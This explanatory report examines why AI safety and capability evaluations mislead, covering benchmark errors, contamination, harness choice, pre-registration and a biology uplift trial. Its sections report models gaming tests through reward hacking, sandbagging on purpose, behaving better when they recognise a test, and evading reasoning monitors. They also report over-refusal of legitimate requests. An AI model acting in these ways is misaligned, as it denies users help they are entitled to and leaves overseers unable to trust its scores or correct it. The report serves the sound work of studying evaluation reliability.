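Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, added Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were getting better at the first three tiers. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the original 50 problems, typically after a few weeks' research on each. The best model at launch scored about 5%. Epoch AI suggested on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

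GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported a score of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then replaced the problem set in June. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September.

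Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved, so every problem in the set now has a correct solution from some model. Jay Pantone, the mathematician at Marquette University who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's approach was close to his own. His account suggests that the saturation reflects real mathematical ability, at least on that problem.

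The 5% and 97.6% scores still can't be compared directly, because they come from different problem sets. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If models could not get credit for any of those 19, about 30 of the 48 private problems were sound, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were 38% of all the private problems but about 60% of the sound ones. Much of the apparent rise from 38% to GPT-5.5's 75% could therefore have come from the corrections. The overall improvement is still very large, since the same adjustment would raise the launch score only from 5% to about 8%.

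### Ceilings in the test itself

A model can't get credit for a problem whose recorded answer is wrong unless it makes the same mistake. Faulty problems therefore create a ceiling below 100%, which can look like a limit on what models can do.

Errors in FrontierMath may have limited how high a model could score. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher combined many runs of many models, including GPT-5. 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run, and the researcher guessed that even endless repetition would leave the figure below 70%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were correct, no model could have scored much above 67%. The 70% and 67% figures may be close partly by chance, but errors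 in the test probably explain some of the limit the researcher estimated.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives smaller examples. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected a correct answer to one Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Because the test has only 48 problems, that mistake lowered each score by two percentage points. Several models had also correctly answered a public sample problem as written, but the problem contained an error.

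QbitAI reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the resulting update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The human review makes the corrections more credible, although a search that starts with problems flagged by models might miss mistakes that the models share.

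Coding tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from a software project and checks its solution by running automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, so higher scores might reflect familiarity.

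| Test | What the reviewers examined | Problems found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, all tiers | All 350 problems | 147 (42%) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 alone | All 50 problems | 19 (38%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that models often failed | At least 82 (59.4%) |

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This share is lower than the 59.4% because faulty problems are more common among those that models fail. It is still enough to keep a competent model's score well below 100%, and is much larger than the few points that usually separate leading models.

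Errors of this kind make models look less capable than they are. An outsider who saw scores level off at 60% on a test of dangerous abilities might conclude that models had reached their limit, when the plateau was caused by mistakes in the answer key. Anyone who uses such scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs evidence that a competent person or model could have scored higher.

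### The limit of METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have a different kind of ceiling. In May 2026, METR said it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and it had placed Claude Mythos Preview at about that level.

Suppose a test's longest tasks are 16 hours long, and a model still completes 60% of them. Its time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If the rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the length doubles, the horizon is 32 hours; if it falls by 5 points, the horizon is 64 hours. Without longer tasks, the estimate depends on how quickly we assume the success rate falls. METR can still report a horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is useful to someone worried that models can do too much, but it can't reassure anyone that models can't do more.

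### Novices in a laboratory

High scores on biology tests would be more informative if researchers knew how those scores translate into success in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial to study this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

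Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

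Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen the AI group's models partly because the models scored well on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those scores did not lead to a detectable advantage in completing the sequence.

The participants' experience suggests some reasons. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so better training in using the models might have helped them. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

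The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

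The trial was too small to show much about the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result ran from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A developer can't reasonably cite this result as proof that the models gave no help.

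Newer models add uncertainty, because they might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and people may have become better at using them. The trial also excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested novices, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help to well-resourced teams. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

A rise in quiz scores doesn't show how much more a model would help novices either, because the trial tested only one generation of models. Nobody knows whether a model that scored ten points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test would help one more novice in a hundred or twenty more. To find out, researchers would have to run similar trials with models at several levels of ability.

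### What the remedies cost

Harder questions are the obvious response, and Epoch AI has already written some. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Astra solved only two, according to 量子位. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that, by the end of July, AI had solved three of the 50 initially unsolved problems in another of its collections.

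Models still have room to improve on these tests, but weaker models may all score zero, and no human score exists for comparison. The method is also hard to apply to biological weapons, because no safe procedure can confirm that a new weapon would work, whereas a computer can check a new proof. The automatic grader in Anthropic's DNA-screening test had a related problem.

Keeping questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but models that have learned to solve the problems can still saturate the test. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 were private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of those it had shared. This is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant. Secrecy also means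 that fewer people can find mistakes in the questions, which may partly explain why so many FrontierMath errors lasted until 2026.

Replacing test questions regularly gives models less time to learn them. OpenAI tried this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had already seen the older flaws, so it built another set using flaws from June to August 2026.

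| Model | ExploitBench | New flaws, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The new set gives Astra room to improve and shows a much clearer difference between the models. But someone who saw only 100% followed by 39% might think Astra had become safer. The lower scores also don't show how much the old results depended on familiarity, because the new flaws might be harder to exploit. Testing both models on both sets makes the change easier to interpret, but testers would have to repeat this each time they replaced the questions.

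Trials with people measure something closer to the danger, but they are slow. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The results appeared six months after the work ended, when the models were no longer current. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate would require at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had. A company that releases a model every few months can't wait for a trial of that size each time, but it could use occasional trials to check whether its faster tests are valid.

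Once a model can do something dangerous, testing its safeguards becomes more important than measuring the last few points of its score on ability tests. Transformer describes refusal tests and "control evaluations", in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safety measures and check whether it could. These tests can also reach a limit, when the measured failure rate falls to zero. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a test had 100 independent cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and a new kind of attack might succeed much more often.

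### Rules that name a test

Suppose that in July 2025 a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been below the limit. Its score might have been above the limit if only the sound problems were counted, so correcting the test could have changed the model's legal status without any change in the model. Lawmakers would also have had to decide whether the limit applied to the original 50 problems, including those with errors, or to whichever version Epoch AI currently used. By September 2026, Astra would have been far above the limit, as would any stronger successor.

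As models saturate a test, a rule that adds safeguards above a certain score covers more of them, which at least errs on the side of caution. A rule that permits release above a certain score instead allows more models to be released. China's standard, with its 90% pass mark, is of this second type. If every model learns to pass, the standard no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, yet each can still truthfully report that it met the standard. Monthly updates to the question banks may slow this down.

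The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of tests to licensed organisations, but somebody would still have to decide when a test had become obsolete. Regulators could help by requiring developers to publish the highest score that a test can meaningfully measure. If a model scored at or near that level, its developer could no longer use the test in an inability argument and would have to defend the release with a harder test or with evidence about the model's safeguards.

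## How can a model score well without being safe?

An unsafe model can pass a safety test even when the test is new and hard. Sometimes this is because of how the developer trained the model or chose which results to publish. The test may also reward the wrong thing, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Most of these can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a company that collects text from the web will pick up some test questions by accident, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell this from cheating.

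### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can make a model look safer than it is because the model has already learned the right responses to some of the test questions. If a model has learned to refuse 60% of the harmful requests in a test, and refuses 70% of harmful requests it has never seen, it will score 88%, but people who write new harmful requests will still get an answer 30% of the time. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason.

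Even the developer can be wrong about what it trained on. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that Anthropic had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic said it had trained on a reshuffled set drawn from both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set not used in training. The new scores are much better evidence of the model's ability, but readers of the original card could not have found the mistake.

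A developer can also train a model for a test without using its questions, by writing thousands of similar ones. This can make the model safer if the new questions are varied enough. It helps much less if the model learns to handle only the test's format and wording.

Ordinary development creates some of this pressure. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often responds to a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour by building a fixed test for it and tracking scores across models. That is sensible, but developers who also use the test to choose between fixes will favour those that raise its score, including some that don't work elsewhere. A second test that nobody uses during development would help reveal which fixes don't carry over.

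### Publishing the best version

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 led to a dispute about which version of a model a score described. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version optimised for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators tested the version the public could download, it came 32nd.

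Meta had described the high-scoring version as experimental in its announcement, so it had partly disclosed the difference. The operators said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and that they would update the policy. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results a little and used different models for different benchmarks.

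Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed that luck affects scores by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received different scores.

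*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a model gains from training on data from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. When 70% of the model's fine-tuning data came from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a related test designed to predict people's preferences rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the model had become much better at producing answers that the leaderboard's users like without becoming more knowledgeable.

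The operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the system was not made unfair to others when one company chose to submit more. This is a reasonable answer to rivals who complain about unfairness, but it does not help readers who see only the winning score.

Chatbot Arena measures preferences rather than safety, but developers can select safety results in the same way. A company might test several versions of a model's safeguards and publish results only for the version it releases. The published score is probably a little too good if it is the one that led the company to choose that version, but running a fresh test on the chosen version avoids this problem.

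### The choice of harness

GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. The test places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the information available to a model while it works.

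Both scores are accurate. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software built for it. OpenAI described the test as saturated, which is true with the custom harness but clearly false with the shared one.

For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score a model gets with better software around it would matter more, because an attacker can build such software too. Unlike a developer advertising its product, one arguing that its model lacks dangerous abilities benefits from a low score. It could test the model with only basic software, report the lower score truthfully, and leave readers with far too low an estimate of the danger.

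Smaller changes can also make scores hard to compare. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose faulty questions OpenAI exposed, has 500 tasks, but companies ran them in many different ways before OpenAI retired the benchmark.

| Model | How the developer ran SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning turned off |
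| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the Claude 4 set-up, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning turned on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 trials |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, averaged over 10 trials |

OpenAI kept using the 477-task subset for later models, so its scores were more consistent than Anthropic's. But the two companies' scores were not directly comparable. A model that solved 80% of the 477 tasks would have solved between 76% and 81% of all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That range is as large as many gaps between leading models.

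These changes have innocent explanations. The weeks before a launch are hectic, and if technical problems ruin some of ten planned trials, a company may report five rather than delay the release. Newer models can reason in ways older ones could not, so testing them with the old settings might underestimate them. Developers also train models to work with particular tools, so a shared harness may put some models at a disadvantage.

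A company can show how a change in test set-up affects scores by running the old and new models with both set-ups. Anthropic did this when it updated the harness for the Virology Capabilities Test, and the ranking of two models reversed. If Anthropic had published only one score for each model, a reader might have mistaken the effect of the new harness for a difference between the models.

### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

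A test can also measure the wrong thing, even if its set of questions is fair and its harness is well documented. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

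Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses to discuss these subjects at all could get a perfect score on a refusal test, but Anthropic counts this as a failure because a person in crisis would not get the support and directions to human help they needed.

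The table below shows three invented models that receive equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests about cybersecurity.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | What a refusal score alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | Safest |
| B | 96% | 4% | Slightly less safe |
| C | 60% | 1% | Least safe |

Model A can't tell an attacker from somebody protecting their own network, and helps neither. Model B is much better at telling them apart, but it comes second if the report gives only the first column. The second column shows the difference. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a test of risks to national security and public safety, covers both measures by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones. Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, also counts both harm and needless refusal as failures.

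Real models can also score well by refusing too often. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of questions in OpenAI's tests of false statements. The refusals kept them from stating falsehoods but made them much less useful. A reader who saw only a low rate of false answers might have thought the models knew more than they did.

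Tests that stop after one request also miss gradual escalation, which is how people often get harmful information. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, but turns out to be planning a romance scam. Each question may look harmless on its own, so Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate.

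A model's score can depend heavily on how many questions each test conversation contains. If a model had a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each question, independently of the others, it would pass 98% of one-question tests but only about 82% of ten-question conversations. In real conversations the answers are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal might get a harmful answer in considerably more than 18% of ten-question conversations.

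The grader can also be wrong. Companies often use AI models as judges because there are too many answers for people to read. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models from their own developer. A judge might approve a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses 40% of them, the reported rate will be 6%. Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts, which would let developers estimate how many harmful answers the judges miss.

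### When a safety score mostly measures ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether higher scores on safety tests reflected progress on safety or simply more capable models. They combined many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

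The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when the rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Someone who knew only the models' general ability could then predict most of the safety ranking.

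Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with general ability. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks depended less on general ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe, as one would expect. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

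A safety property can matter even if it correlates strongly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer false statements because it knows more, which benefits its users. The problem comes when a developer cites that improvement as evidence that the model is safer in general. The same increase in ability may help the model write malware, which the truthfulness score would not show.

The exact correlations come from models available in 2024 and may be different now, but the concern about what safety tests measure has continued. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that developers use measurement theory to connect a benchmark with what it is meant to show about the world, and state what it can't measure.

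A developer could make a safety score easier to interpret by also publishing the score that its model's general ability would predict. If the model did much better than predicted, readers would have some reason to credit the developer's safety work. If it did only as well as predicted, the improvement probably came with the model's greater capability.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even if the developer has chosen the right questions and measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises half of a developer's tests, it will misbehave in 5.5% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 1.9%, although it still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test.

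*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this problem by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It reports that in one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run did not include safety training, so the increase was not simply a result of teaching the model to behave well in tests.

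The researchers also tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they changed its reasoning so that it recognised a test, and more when they removed that recognition. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the awareness themselves.

In the same study, researchers trained models to avoid covert actions. The rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned tests more often, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. The 20.6% figure is also limited because it counts only awareness that the model put into words.

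Newer measurements show the effect can also go the other way. OpenAI studied models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how somebody might be testing or scoring them. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test can help explain the difference. For instance, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to get around.

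Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they got the rate of misbehaviour wrong. That might be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but somebody deciding whether either is safe enough to release needs to know the actual rate, and the test result could be too high or too low.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Because thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, he takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI's finding about warnings makes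 this less certain, but that finding concerns one kind of behaviour and may not apply to a model trying to conceal something.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers this possible. A person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could do so on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce later monitoring. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Sandbagging would undermine the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, just as poor elicitation does.

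The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to the same article, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic computer systems. OpenAI has tested models by asking them to continue real conversations with the identifying details removed. For tasks that use software tools, it has another model imitate the tools' responses, but mistakes in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next.

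### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also score well by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing what the testers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, traces this to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful results. If an unintended shortcut also earns the reward, training can make the model more likely to take it.

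METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found increasingly clear examples of models from several developers cheating to raise their scores. Some exploited errors in the scoring software, while others interfered with the set-up of the task. METR did not think the models had simply misunderstood the instructions, because they showed awareness that users would not want them to cheat and rejected such strategies when asked about them. A model can therefore cheat on a task even if it answers questions about cheating correctly.

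A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 6 and cheats in 8.

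| How testers treat the 8 cheating attempts | Success rate | The model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 6 of 20, or 30% | Below 16 hours |
| Left out | 6 of 12, or 50% | About 16 hours |
| As successes | 14 of 20, or 70% | Above 16 hours |

A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so the treatment of those 8 attempts decides whether the horizon falls below, at or above 16 hours. METR's current tasks also cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and METR did not regard its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. The estimate of over 270 hours is therefore poor evidence that the model could do several weeks' work honestly.

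The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Somebody who wants to use the model to write software should count cheating as failure, because the software won't work. Somebody worried about dangerous abilities can't assume that the model would have failed without cheating, since it may have taken the shortcut only because it was easier. The range from 11.3 to over 270 hours shows that the model cheated often enough to make the measurement unreliable.

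The testing company Gray Swan compared this behaviour across developers in late 2026, as part of a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
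| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The gap between them and the bottom two is far too large to come from one or two unlucky runs. The order at the top is less certain, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the ways a model might exploit a test, even if Gray Swan ran each one many times. The tracker also can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats in general or has become good at recognising tests of cheating. OpenAI's own card makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

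A low rate of reward hacking doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. The tracker also measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and in 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. A single "safety score" that averaged these results would hide the differences that matter to a customer.

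Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But Gray Swan developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. An OpenAI model came first for reward hacking, but an Nvidia model came last for prompt injection, so the results don't suggest consistent favouritism. The ties are still a good reason to want a second organisation to repeat the tests.

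### What an outsider could detect

Some of these problems are visible in a good system card, while others require access to the model or the company's records.

| Problem | What a system card can reveal | What further access can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Only what the developer knows and discloses | Copies of test questions in the training data, though reworded ones are harder to find |
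| Selection among versions | Whether the tested and released versions differ, if the card identifies both | Unpublished results, if the company kept them |
| Choice of harness | The settings, if the card lists them | The score with a different harness |
| Too many refusals | The rate for harmless requests, if the card gives it | Responses to the outsider's own requests |
| Ability presented as safety | Whether safety scores rise with general ability | Usually little more |
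| Reward hacking | The rate the developer found and how it scored cheating | Full records of what the model did |
| Evaluation awareness | The rate the developer found | Written reasoning, internal activity and behaviour in real use |
| Sandbagging | Almost nothing | Signs of hidden ability, though testers may miss them |

Customers can also check whether a model refuses harmless questions or try it with another harness, but they usually can't search its training data or see results that the company chose not to publish.

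Anthropic doesn't intend to make all of that information public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says some of it is commercially sensitive, including information about training, and some could help malicious people. Instead, it has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with access to training information could look for contamination that a card wouldn't show.

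OpenAI has made similar arrangements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company as offering them its training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training. The saved versions could show whether a model began to recognise tests before or after its safety scores improved. If the two changes happened together, the evaluators would have good reason to doubt the improvement.

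Even with access, evaluators may miss a model that recognises tests without saying so and misbehaves only in rare situations. In an assessment published by Redwood Research, a researcher was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later. He thought this mattered more for more capable successors than for models at the level of Claude Mythos, which seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

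If an unsafe model behaved perfectly in every test, it would be as likely to pass as a safe one. The likelihood ratio of a pass would be 1, so passing would not help testers tell the two apart, however many tests they ran. Testers would need evidence that didn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as records of its real use or an examination of its internal workings.

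## Would registering evaluations in advance make results more believable?

Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any given version of a safety test. If its developer tries ten independent versions, perhaps with different harnesses or questions, the model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least one. The developer can then truthfully report a pass, and a reader who doesn't know about the other nine attempts will give it far too much weight.

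The table shows how quickly a pass loses its value as evidence. It assumes that a safe model passes each version 95% of the time and that the reader starts out 50% confident that the model is safe.

| Versions tried, with the best one reported | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 79% |
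| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

The loss is smaller when the versions resemble each other, but the unpublished results can matter more than the published one. If the developer disclosed all ten results and the model had passed only once, the reader should be almost certain that it was unsafe, because a safe model would normally pass nine or ten times.

Pre-registration deals with this by making the developer say beforehand which version counts. The developer can still run the other nine, but it can't present one of them as the planned test.

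### PREP-Eval, step by step

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure for registering AI evaluations. The name stands for "Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations". Anka Reuel is one of the authors, and two others work at the EU's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases:

1. **Goals.** Evaluators write down why they are running the evaluation, what they are testing and how precise the answer has to be. They also list their resources and anything likely to go wrong.
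2. **Design.** They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify how they will analyse the results.
3. **Plan and registration.** They set a timetable, ask others to review the plan and deposit it in a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** They check the set-up and run pilots before the full test, and they document anything they change.
5. **Analysis.** They look for unexpected patterns, carry out the planned analysis and work out how uncertain the result is.
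6. **Conclusions.** They decide what to do next, explain every departure from the plan, and file the final report beside the original registration.

In the design phase, evaluators also have to name the main quantity they want to estimate. For red-teaming, Carro and colleagues want that quantity to be risk, estimated from how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. Red-teamers usually try to find as many problems as possible, but the number they find depends heavily on how long they look.

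Evaluators may keep the registration private or show it only to a trusted reviewer, which suits tests with dangerous content, but a private plan is persuasive only to the people who can see it. Public registration also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by running the test first and then registering a plan that fits the result. If reviewers ask for even a small change to the plan, a developer that has already finished the test can't easily make that change.

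Carro and colleagues say the protocol isn't well suited to very short timelines or to routine tests with settled methods. Both are common before a model's release. METR, for example, had only ten business days with Opus 5.5. The objection is weaker for routine tests, because a developer could reuse an earlier registration and change only the model's name.

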